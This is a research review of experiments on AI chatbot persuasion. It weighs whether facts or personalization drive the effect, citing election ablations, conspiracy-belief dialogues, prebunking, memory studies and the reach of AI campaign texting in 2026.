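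The point about campaigns is good, but the point about attitudes only partly answers the objection. A profile can predict what someone thinks without predicting which argument will change their mind. A persuader may be able to infer from party membership that a voter opposes a carbon tax, but this doesn't help them choose an argument if the same one works best on supporters and opponents alike. The objection to demographics also applies to personality. Knowing that someone is extraverted only helps if extraverts respond differently to arguments about policy, and their preference for a livelier phone ad is weak evidence that they do.

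Researchers have tested parts of the claim that deeper information would work better. The British study went beyond demographics by giving models people's opinions and their reasons for them, in their own words. This is arguably the most relevant information a persuader could have, yet the gain was still under one point. But the study didn't measure personality or moral values. For the moral reframing strategy, researchers told the model to appeal to people's values without telling it what they were, so the strategy's poor result isn't a test of matching messages to known values.

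The evidence for matching messages to personality is more favourable. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies comparing political ads that were and weren't tailored to people's personalities. The tailored ads were more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned people about the tailoring. But much of the work on personality comes from two groups of researchers, and much of it relies on people's ratings of ads.

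*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026) has since reviewed the field, sorting studies by the type and source of the personal information, how complex the personalization is and how it reaches the recipient. *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about the review in Kellogg Insight, which Teeny's business school publishes, says studies commonly find that individualized messages work better than generic ones. That is hard to reconcile with the largest experiments, which found a tiny gain or none. The article also notes that most studies have matched messages to a single trait, although AI could take many into account at once, and that too much personalization could put people off.

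The strongest claim for personalization, that a capable model with a detailed psychological profile would be much more persuasive, remains largely untested. Matz and colleagues gave up on fuller profiles because of the limits of an early version of ChatGPT, and even the British and donation studies used models from early 2025 or before.

Testing the claim would take far fewer than 70,000 people. If deeper traits matter as much as Teeny and Matz suggest, the gain should be well above half a point, and larger gains can be detected with smaller samples. With the same spread of 20 points, 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect a gain of 2 points. One group would read the best generic argument a current model could write about a policy, and another would read arguments the same model wrote from each person's full personality and moral profile. A third group would read arguments based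 only on demographics, to show whether the deeper information makes the argument more persuasive.

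## Removing facts and removing personalization in one experiment

The British study introduced facts through an instruction but personalization mostly through training. A more direct comparison, called an ablation, starts with a chatbot that uses both, removes one at a time and measures how much of the effect disappears. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this with Polish voters before the 2025 presidential election.

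### Four experiments on voters

The Polish experiment was one of four in the paper.

| Experiment | People | Choice | Gap between the two sides (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Kamala Harris or Donald Trump | 2.9 |
| Massachusetts, 2024 | 501 | Yes or no to legalizing psychedelic drugs | 22.7 (193 people without strong views) |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre | 10.0 |
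| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki | 9.9 |

In the three experiments about candidates, people first chose the issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. (Half of the Americans chose a personal quality, such as integrity, instead.) All participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the candidates, picked at random. Before and after the conversation, they rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other).

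These three experiments had no control group. The gap is the difference between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the rival's, so it combines movement in both directions. In Poland, preferences moved 5.2 points toward whichever candidate the AI supported. The figure to compare with the British study's average of 9.4 points is therefore about 5, not the full gap of about 10.

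In the Massachusetts experiment, the control group for people with strong views heard an AI argue that cats are better than dogs. Compared with that group, strong opponents of legalization moved 14.8 points toward it after hearing the case for it, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away after hearing the case against.

The manuscript that Lin and colleagues first sent to *Nature* covered only the two American experiments. In the peer review file that the journal later published, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that the researchers had only observed which strategies were associated with persuasion, without varying them. The researchers ran the Canadian and Polish experiments in response. They suggest that the gap between Harris and Trump was so small because Americans already knew a lot about Trump and because the AI had mixed instructions to win over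 people who supported the other candidate while also discouraging them from voting. They dropped the second instruction in Canada and Poland.

### What the AI knew in each condition

Lin and colleagues randomly assigned the Polish participants to four versions of the AI, all running on either a GPT model or DeepSeek.

The baseline AI received information on whom the person intended to vote for, how strongly they preferred one candidate, how likely they were to vote and which issue they cared about most. It also received the sentences they had written about that issue. Its instructions were to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based", to use analogies and to answer the person's concerns.

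The no-facts AI had the same information about the person but had to "keep it general" and avoid specific facts and any "reason-based persuasion strategies". The Canadian experiment also included this condition, and one message compared Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, then to a skilled gardener.

The non-personalized AI received none of the personal information. It got a request for a generic message instead of the person's own sentences, and was told to give "broad, universally applicable reasons". It could still read and briefly acknowledge what people typed during the conversation, but it wasn't supposed to adapt its tone or content. One of its messages praised Trzaskowski's record as mayor of Warsaw and his support for Poland's membership in the European Union.

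The non-specific AI still had all the personal information but got no advice on how to persuade. It sometimes used that information clumsily. One message quoted a person's survey answer back to them in a sentence that began "Your 89/100 chance of voting shows".

### Effects on candidate preference

| Condition | People | Had personal information | Gap (points) | Change from baseline (95% interval) |
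|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 523 | Yes | 9.9 | |
| No facts | 539 | Yes | 2.2 | −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) |
| Non-personalized | 518 | No | 8.4 | −1.6 (−6.0 to 2.9) |
| Non-specific | 538 | Yes | 8.1 | −1.8 (−6.3 to 2.7) |

Removing facts eliminated about 78% of the effect in Poland. In Canada it reduced the gap from 10.0 to 4.2 points, or by 59%. Without facts, the AI that argued for Nawrocki had no clear effect on Polish voters overall, and his supporters moved 3.3 points away from him. This apparent backfire may be partly an artefact of their starting near one end of the scale, but there was no control group to check this.

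Removing personalization reduced the gap by an estimated 16%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.487). But this doesn't show that personalization contributed nothing. The interval runs from a loss of 61% of the effect to a gain of 29%. Given the standard error of 2.28 points, the smallest loss that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was

2.8 × 2.28 ≈ 6.4 points,

or nearly two-thirds of the baseline effect. The result fits the British study's estimate of 0.43 points for personalization, but it would also fit a contribution ten times as large.

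The gap was 6.2 points larger without personalization than without facts, and the standard errors in the paper's tables imply a 95% interval of roughly 2.3 to 10.0 points for that difference. So the experiment gives good evidence that removing facts reduced the gap more than removing personalization did, although it doesn't show precisely how much personalization contributed.

The average may also hide differences between voters. Removing personalization seems to have weakened the effect on people who leaned toward Nawrocki and strengthened it on people who leaned toward Trzaskowski. The pattern is only just significant (p = 0.046), and testing whether it is real would take another experiment.

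### What else the instructions removed

The no-facts condition also changed the AI's other persuasive strategies. In the peer review file, one referee called the condition's instructions "extremely lobotomizing" and asked what an unspecific fact would be. Lin and colleagues replied with examples of the AI's messages and an analysis of its strategies. The instructions had almost eliminated facts and evidence, as intended, but the AI also did much less to answer objections in advance or to make people think the issue through. It relied more on stories, rapport and enthusiasm.

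If the subject had been a tram line, this AI couldn't have said that the line would carry 30,000 people a day or argued that a tram takes up less road space than the cars it replaces. The 78% loss therefore reflects the removal of both facts and reasoning. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims or show that the claims had to be true. Testing an AI that could reason from general principles but not cite anything specific would help separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning.

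The non-personalized condition also changed several things at once. The AI had no profile, couldn't focus on the person's chosen issue or adapt to their replies, told fewer stories, and built less rapport. In the British study, a chatbot without a profile could still respond freely to what people typed. The Polish AI lost much more and still kept most of its effect, which makes the result more impressive. But the instructions only reduced personalization, while they removed almost all facts, which could make facts look somewhat more important than they are.

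Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, political communication researchers who signed their referee report, raised another objection. They pointed out that the AI had been polite, factual and personal, but that its instructions had told it to be. Lin and colleagues answered with the non-specific condition, which gave the AI no advice on how to argue. It still used nearly the same strategies as the baseline AI, apart from telling fewer stories, and there was no clear loss of persuasiveness, which suggests that models argue this way by default.

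The researchers also reported a Bayes factor of 23.8 for that comparison, meaning that the data were about 24 times as likely if the advice made no difference as under the alternative they tested. This figure concerns the advice, not personalization, and it depends on how large a difference the alternative predicts. The ordinary 95% interval still includes a loss of 6.3 points.

### Votes and turnout

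The results are less clear for how people said they would vote. With the baseline AI, the share who would vote for Trzaskowski in the first round was 9.5 percentage points higher after hearing the case for him than after hearing the case for Nawrocki. Removing facts lowered this difference by 2.8 points (95% interval −3.3 to 8.9), and removing personalization lowered it by 1.8 (−4.7 to 8.3). Neither change was significant, and neither were the changes for the share who would vote for Nawrocki.

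That may be because a vote is a cruder measure than a 100-point scale. Lin and colleagues also asked about a runoff between the two men. Removing facts cut the 13.3-point effect on support for Nawrocki in the runoff by 7.7 points (p = 0.025), but this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. For both candidates in both rounds, removing facts reduced the estimated effect more than removing personalization did. These four comparisons use the same people, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be. The evidence is clearer in Canada, where removing facts cut the 9.8-point effect on support for Poilievre by 6.9 points.

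Personalization did seem to matter for turnout. Among people who favoured Trzaskowski from the start, those who talked to the AI supporting him rated their chance of voting 4.4 points higher than those who talked to the AI supporting Nawrocki. Removing personalization reduced this effect by 5.2 points (p = 0.016), enough to eliminate it.

The missing personal information was probably not the reason, because the non-specific AI had all of it and its effect on turnout fell even more, by 6.0 points (p = 0.013). The advice on how to persuade may have helped mobilize supporters, or the baseline result may have been unusually high by chance. Among Nawrocki's supporters, by contrast, the baseline AI did not clearly affect turnout, and the estimates were higher without personalization and without the advice. More than half of each candidate's supporters had said beforehand that they were certain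 to vote, which left little room to increase turnout.

### Why the transcripts pointed to personalization

In the first version of their paper, Lin and colleagues reported that personalization, meaning responding to a person's particular beliefs and concerns, was a strong predictor of persuasion in the conversations about Harris and Trump. They compiled 27 strategies from research on political persuasion and from suggestions by OpenAI's o1 model. They had two other models score how much the AI used each strategy in each transcript, then used a regression to identify the strategies that best predicted how much people's views changed.

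However, the amount of personalization was not randomly assigned, and it depended partly on the participant. Someone who writes three sentences about their mother's wait for surgery gives the AI much more to respond to than someone who writes "health care." If people who write more are also more open to changing their minds, personalized conversations will look more persuasive even if personalization has no effect.

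To see how large this distortion can be, suppose that 100 talkative people each move 6 points and 100 curt people each move 2, regardless of how the AI argues.

| | Personalized conversations | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Talkative people (move 6 points) | 80 | 20 |
| Curt people (move 2 points) | 20 | 80 |
| Average movement (points) | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Judging by the transcripts, personalization nearly doubles the effect. If the researchers instead switched personalization off for a random half of the participants, both halves would have the same mix of talkative and curt people, and both would move 4 points.

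Lin and colleagues recognized this problem with another strategy, "address objections." They left it off their list because an AI can answer objections only when someone raises them, and whether people raise them is probably related to how willing they are to change their minds. The same reasoning applies to personalization, though less strongly, because the AI always had some personal information to work with.

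The results may also conflict because personalization helped in the American election but not in the Polish one. Lin and colleagues leave both explanations open. Even in the transcripts, personalization wasn't strongly linked to persuasion in Canada or Poland, so the results differ partly by country and not only by method. Settling the question would require an American experiment with a non-personalized condition.

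The transcripts and the experiments agreed about facts, but the transcripts alone couldn't have shown which of the two links was causal. The British study's correlation between claims and persuasion is less vulnerable to this problem because it compared average results for instructions that the researchers assigned at random.

The evidence that politeness matters is still of the weaker kind. Vargiu and Nai (2025) wrote in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, their *Nature* commentary on the paper, that "a hopeful lesson is that civility and facts still matter". The Canadian and Polish experiments support the claim about facts. But every version of the AI that had instructions about manner was told to be respectful, and the non-specific version was polite without being asked, so no condition tested an AI making the same case rudely.

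## Replies, memory and personal decisions

Experiments that compare chatbots with and without a profile of the user may underestimate the effect of personalization. In most of them, even the chatbot without a profile adapts its replies to what people type. Most also test persuasion about policies or candidates, where someone's age or income may have little to do with which side is right. They usually measure one short conversation, although a person may talk to the same assistant for months.

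### Conversation compared with a static message

In the British study, talking to a chatbot was about three points more persuasive than reading a static message, an advantage of 41% in one comparison and 52% in another. If that entire advantage came from tailoring replies to the person, this would be a far stronger form of personalization than using a profile, which made conversations only about 5% more persuasive.

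Even then, most of the effect would be generic. If a conversation is 41% more persuasive than a static message, the static message achieves 1 / 1.41, or 71%, of the conversation's effect. If the conversation is 52% more persuasive, the static message achieves 66%. Fitted replies could therefore account for at most about a third of the effect, unless something else about conversations makes them less persuasive.

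The real share is probably smaller, because a conversation also takes longer, contains more information and makes people write down their thoughts. The experiment that slowed the AI down suggests that each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points. At that rate, a conversation with a little more than twice as many claims as the static message would gain three points, even if none of the claims were tailored to the person.

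The Polish election experiment came closer to isolating the contribution of tailored replies, but its result was too imprecise to show whether they accounted for a third of the effect or none of it.

A better test would pair people who hold the same view for similar reasons. One would debate the chatbot, and the other would read the chatbot's side of that debate, one message at a time and at the same pace. The reader would also type a response to each message, but these responses would not affect the messages that followed. Both would see the same claims for the same length of time, but only the debater would get replies to what they had said.

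### Conspiracy theories in people's own words

The best-known evidence for fitted replies is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later, according to the summary published with the data. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had failed because the evidence was not compelling or tailored enough. In an MIT Sloan article, Pennycook said that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

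Replies may be more persuasive here when they address a person's own reasons for a belief. If someone thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave, evidence about moon rocks may be just as good as an explanation of the flag, but it doesn't address their reason. A chatbot can ask people for their reasons, which the writer of a generic message has to guess.

Yazan and colleagues point out that every conversation in which the AI argued against a theory in the 2024 study was personalized, so the study couldn't show how much personalization helped. A follow-up, *Just the facts*, compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted despite most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that these variations identified "relevant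 facts and evidence" as the key ingredient. That supports the case for factual argument, but whether a fact is relevant depends partly on which theory the person holds and why.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two kinds of tailoring among 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Each participant described a specific claim, and an AI fact-checked it. One version of the AI tailored the information it gave, and the other tailored its argument to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between them.

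Appealing to people's values had no detectable advantage over tailored information, which fits the small gains from using profiles in political experiments. But both versions answered the person's claim, so comparing them can't show whether answering it mattered. Comparing them with the simple statement can't show this either, because that statement lacked evidence and also wasn't tailored to the person.

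### A conversation or a list of facts

Costello, Rabb and colleagues did include a generic alternative with evidence. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy explained their theory, an AI summarized it in a statement, and the participants rated how true the statement was from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the theory with a version of Google's Gemini, read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event, or talk to Gemini about cats and dogs.

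| | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who suspected a conspiracy | 472 | 1,042 |
| Conversation's effect, compared with cats and dogs (points) | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Conversation's effect, compared with the list (points) | −5.6 | −6.5 |
| Implied effect of the list (points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The list had less than a fifth of the conversation's effect, whereas the British static messages had about two-thirds. One explanation is that tailored replies matter more for conspiracy theories. Some people believed Trump's team had staged the shooting, for example, while others believed Democrats had planned it, and a single list can't address every theory equally well.

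The other explanation is that the list was a weak comparison. It gave facts without arguing against any theory, and reading it may have taken much less time than the conversation, which averaged about seven minutes. A fairer comparison would use an essay of similar length that argues against the most common theories. The researchers suggest that future work vary the conversation's length and how much it is tailored.

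People were also more likely to quit during the conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the conversation group and nobody dropped out of the list group. The researchers counted dropouts as unchanged, but under worst-case assumptions, the conversation's advantage over the list is no longer certain. In the Kirk experiment, the advantage holds under the same assumptions.

The Trump result is also hard to explain if AI persuades mainly through facts, because almost nothing was known about the gunman at the time. Gemini used less evidence than GPT-4 had used against older conspiracy theories, and it more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended reliable sources. Belief still fell by about as much as in the Kirk experiment, where more was known. Responsiveness may have made up for the missing facts, or these beliefs may have been easier to change because they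 were only days old.

### The same content in two formats

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, kept the content of the two formats much more similar. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people meet it. Shortly before the 2024 US election, 5,432 registered voters either read an article by GPT-4o or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that worked from the same text and could answer questions. The material refuted rumours about voter fraud or errors in voter rolls for some participants and covered other voting topics for the rest. Everyone then read published articles that promoted the rumours and rated their agreement with them.

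Across both formats, an article and a chatbot, prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Linegar and colleagues report that the article worked about as well as the chatbot. If so, tailoring replies to each person added little beyond the information itself.

However, the researchers assigned about 90% of participants to the chatbot, which left only 624 people in the article groups. Judging by the reported standard error, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the formats only if it was at least about 0.46 points, which is larger than the whole effect of prebunking. It could easily have missed an advantage for conversation as large as the one in the British study. The chatbot also followed a script about rumours the researchers had chosen, so it had less to respond to than if people had described their own theories.

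These experiments leave it very uncertain how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes by fitting its replies to what a person says. The claim that personalization adds little is well supported for political profiles, but these experiments don't show that it also holds for replies. A rule that stopped chatbots from storing personal data wouldn't prevent this form of personalization, because people supply the information as they talk.

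### Choosing for oneself

Personal facts could be more persuasive when the choice is personal. A person's age doesn't affect whether a city should build a tram line, but it might affect whether they should put their savings into a risky stock, because someone close to retirement has less time to recover from a loss.

The stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues tested this as well as style matching. For half of the 240 investors, GPT-5.4 received details such as their age, occupation, income, household and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about their life. It might mention a person's income when discussing risk, and their age when discussing how long they could wait for growth. In every group, the AI had the same evidence about the companies and followed the same six steps to argue for its assigned ranking.

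The share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% without the personal arguments to 59.2% with them, an increase of 24 points (95% interval roughly 12 to 36). People who got the personal arguments also moved closer to the AI's ranking, and this result held after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The gain is more impressive because the AI in every group already knew the person's first ranking and their reasons.

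This is the strongest result against the idea that personalization adds little, but the study's other measures make it less clear. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each stock. Those ratings shifted toward the AI's view by 27.6 points with personal arguments and 27.4 without, though the study could have missed a difference of up to about ten points. A small change in opinion can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied stocks, so the personal arguments may mostly have affected people who were close to undecided. Some of the extra ranking changes also seem to have gone in directions the AI hadn't argued for, as if people had reconsidered the question for themselves.

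It also isn't clear that the personal facts persuaded people because they were relevant. The researchers rotated the AI through all six possible rankings regardless of who it was talking to. One 60-year-old investor might hear that their age favoured the steadiest company, and another that it favoured the one with the most room to grow. The AI could therefore use the facts only to present a case it was going to make anyway. Hearing about their own lives may simply have held people's attention. Researchers could test this by comparing facts that bear on the choice, such as income, with facts that don't, such as a favourite sport.

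People noticed the tailoring and said that the AI had influenced them more, but their ratings of its trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness didn't detectably differ. A company that checked only those ratings would have missed the change in people's decisions.

### When background gets in the way

In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that personal references could weaken an argument. Half of the 407 participants talked to an assistant that had information about their job or field of study and their hobbies, and used analogies from these to explain its case. For a nurse, it might compare the flood budget to staffing a hospital ward.

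When the assistant's tone was neutral, it lowered confidence in the experts by 11.5 points without these references and by only 4.4 points with them. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the references reduced the effect by 7.6 points (95% interval 1.0 to 14.2). When the tone was warm, the references seemed to increase the effect, from 4.0 points to 8.2, but that difference could be due to chance. No version was more persuasive than the neutral one without references.

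The table shows how this experiment differed from the one on stocks. For the flood barrier, it gives the results with a neutral tone.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Yazan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | How to rank three stocks as investments | Whether to approve a fictional city's flood budget |
| Personal facts | Age, income, household, job, values and others | Job or field of study, hobbies |
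| Did the AI know the person's first answer? | Yes, with their reasons | No |
| Changed their decision, without and with personal facts | 35.0% and 59.2% | 60.3% and 54.2% of those who had approved the budget |
| Average shift on 0 to 100 ratings, without and with personal facts | 27.4 and 27.6 points | 11.5 and 4.4 points |

A plausible explanation is that facts about a person make an answer more persuasive when they are relevant to the choice and less persuasive when they aren't. The tailored answers about the flood barrier were about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about flood risk. Yazan and colleagues cite older research in which irrelevant information weakened the effect of relevant information. They also suggest that the personal references may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Suspicion seems less likely to be the main reason, because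 the investors also noticed the tailoring and still changed their rankings more often.

The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. A study could do so by asking the same people one question about their own money and one about a city's budget, varying whether the AI used relevant facts, irrelevant facts or none, and measuring both decisions and ratings. Neither experiment found that personal facts raised the 0 to 100 ratings, the kind of measure behind most of the evidence that personalization adds little. If Rahman and colleagues had used only those ratings, their study would have been another that found no effect.

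In both experiments, people had nothing to lose. The investors didn't invest any money, and the flooded city was fictional. Neither study can show how people would respond to an AI's advice about their own operation, loan or divorce. They might check the advice more carefully, or they might be more receptive to an argument built around their own situation.

### Adapting to signals people don't type

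A chatbot could also respond to signals that people give off without meaning to, such as heart rate and pupil size. *Sensed but Not Told* describes an early test of this in virtual reality. Each of the 24 participants had two conversations before learning about the sensing and two after. In each pair, the chatbot received the signals in only one conversation.

People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). Before they knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot more persuasive with the signals (3.8 out of 7) than without them (2.3). After they learned about it, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.3 points, but the study found no clear change in how much the signals shifted opinions. Everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also explain the change in ratings.

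The chatbot was also instructed to use the signals, but a preliminary test suggests that the instruction alone wouldn't have made its replies seem as adapted to emotion. Four judges saw signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotion in 99.6% of cases when it had both the signals and the instruction, but in 15.1% when it had only the instruction.

The chatbot may have been more persuasive with the signals because it asked less and asserted more, rather than because it read anyone's emotions correctly. With the signals, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. The British study offers some support for this explanation, since its least persuasive strategy was deep canvassing, which relies on questions. Researchers could test the explanation by sending the chatbot another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, the signals would have changed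 its manner without giving it useful information about the person it was talking to.

### Five days of advice

People may also become easier to influence as they get used to an assistant that remembers them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a study from Google DeepMind, followed 992 people who talked to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

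- The control version remembered nothing from earlier days.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's previous conversations.
- The survey version received a description of the person, based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate whether or not the AI was personalized. The researchers attribute the rise to repeated exposure. That seems reasonable, but the study had no group without the AI, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same questions every day or from the changing topics.

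Personalization initially made people less willing to follow the AI's advice. After the first day, the survey group rated their willingness 0.39 points lower than the control group, and the memory group 0.34 points lower. If the memory group's difference was real, the AI's instructions to personalize must have caused it, because there were no stored memories to use yet. Willingness then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group, which gained about 0.05 points a day on the control group. At that rate, it would have caught up around the ninth day, four days after the study ended.

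People revealed more about themselves in their messages over time in every group, but the increase was faster among those whose assistant had memory. When asked, the memory group didn't report having disclosed more than the others. This could matter for persuasion later, because an assistant's memory can lead people to tell it more about themselves.

By the end, people in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group showed no such decline. It was clearly more comfortable than the control group with asking experts, and probably with asking friends. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to substitute it for human advisers. If that is right, the kind of personalization matters as well as the amount.

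### Whether small gains build up

The DeepMind study shows what to look for in an experiment on persuasion, although it wasn't one itself, since the AI had no position to argue for. A small gain from personalization may stay small in relative terms over many conversations. Suppose a personalized chatbot moves people 5% further than a generic one in every conversation. If both effects fade at the same rate, it will be 5% ahead after one conversation and still 5% ahead after a hundred, even though the total effect of each chatbot may have grown much larger.

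Personalization becomes more important only if its advantage grows from one conversation to the next. This could happen if the chatbot learns which arguments work on a particular person, or if that person comes to trust it more than a chatbot that forgets them. In the five-day study, the gap between the groups widened for disclosure with the memory version, but not for closeness, competence or usefulness. More disclosure could give a persuader more personal information to use.

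Researchers could test this directly by having an AI argue for the same position over several weeks. Some people would talk to a version with memory, and others would have just as many conversations with a version without it. If the gap between the two groups' opinions grew faster than the effect of the version without memory, memory would be making personalization more important. The position would have to be harmless, such as a preference between two equally good charities. The experiment would therefore still be very different from a scam, where personal knowledge might matter most and an experiment with real stakes would be unethical.

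## From an experimental effect to influence on the public

Persuasion experiments pay participants to stay attentive until the end of a conversation. Those in the expert study, for example, earned about £12 an hour. A campaign has to win voters' attention, and they can delete its text message after the first line. A chatbot that moves paid participants by 10 points may therefore have little influence on the public, and the number of people who talk to it may matter more than how well it argues.

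### Four factors

A simple way to estimate influence is to multiply four numbers:

*total influence* = people reached × share who finish the conversation × effect × share of the effect that lasts.

The total is measured in person-points, so one person moving by 10 points counts the same as ten people moving by one point each. Most of the experiments described so far measured only the effect.

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1% of them finish a conversation with its chatbot. The chatbot moves them by 10 points, and 40% of that shift remains a month later. The table compares the effect of personalized wording that makes the chatbot 5% more persuasive, roughly the gain in the British study, with the effect of doubling the share of voters who finish.

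| | Reached | Finish | Effect (points) | Lasts | Total (person-points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 | 40% | 40,000 |
| Personalized wording | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10.5 | 40% | 42,000 |
| Twice as many finish | 1,000,000 | 2% | 10 | 40% | 80,000 |

Personalized wording adds 2,000 person-points, and doubling the share of people who finish adds 40,000. Even then, the average shift across the million voters is 0.08 points.

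A 5% gain in any of the four numbers would raise the total by 5%, but some have much more room to rise than others. If 1% of people finish, that share could in principle grow a hundredfold. By contrast, the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness in the British study moved people only 1.7 times as far as the average conversation. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

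The four numbers can also affect each other. People who volunteer to discuss politics with a chatbot may have firmer opinions than paid participants, which would make the effect smaller. If personalization kept people talking, it would raise the share who finish, so it could contribute much more than 5% in total.

### How long the effect lasts

A month after the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained at follow-up. In the expert study, the effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months, the longest follow-up of the three. The remaining effect was distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points.

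The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. The expert study found 14% of it left after a median of ten months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would leave about 1% after five months. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts.

The small part of the effect that lasts for months also helps answer the objection that participants merely gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this would hardly explain such a lasting difference.

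How much the fading matters depends on when people have to decide. If a voter talks to a chatbot the evening before an election, the change in opinion only has to last a day to affect the vote. A campaign to change what the public thinks about nuclear power would need the change to last for years, or have to repeat the conversation.

These follow-ups don't show whether personalization makes an effect last longer. If the British study's gain of 0.43 points faded like the rest of the effect, about 0.17 points would remain after a month, which only a very large follow-up could detect.

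### The price of attention

Simon argued in September 2026 that changing a view people already hold is even harder than getting their attention. He thinks both difficulties limit good uses of persuasive AI, such as helping people quit smoking, as much as harmful ones.

A cost estimate also suggests that attention is a bottleneck. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning. That saving of 25% to 52% is modest, given that AI can write arguments for almost nothing. Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from reaching people.

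If so, making the chatbot 5% more persuasive would lower the cost to between $46 and $71 per persuaded voter, assuming the personal data cost nothing. Doubling the share of people who finish would lower it to between $24 and $38.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Several American campaigns tried using AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterms. The chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

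A human usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, as a Republican strategist explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Convos, one company selling the service, advises campaigns to have the chatbot write a sentence, introduce itself and ask a question. The messages that worked best in the expert study were much longer and full of facts, so a format that gets more people to reply may make each conversation less persuasive.

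Few people replied anyway.

| Campaign or company | Contacted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin Supreme Court election, April 2026 | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replied (about 0.9%) |
| Vector Political, first half of 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%) |
| One midterm campaign | Not stated | 1.7% of targeted voters replied |

The Wisconsin figures come from the group that sent the texts, as reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A partner at Vector Political gave NPR the company's figures. He also said that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, so 0.5% to 2% of recipients would have a long conversation. His response rate is hard to reconcile with his count of conversations, unless most people got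 several texts or the company doesn't count short exchanges.

Even on generous assumptions, the effect of such a campaign would be small. If 10,000 people in Wisconsin replied, finished a conversation and each moved 10 points, the average shift across the 1.1 million voters would be 0.09 points. The group's preferred candidate, Chris Taylor, won easily, but that isn't evidence the texts worked. Measuring their effect would require a random group of similar voters who got no texts.

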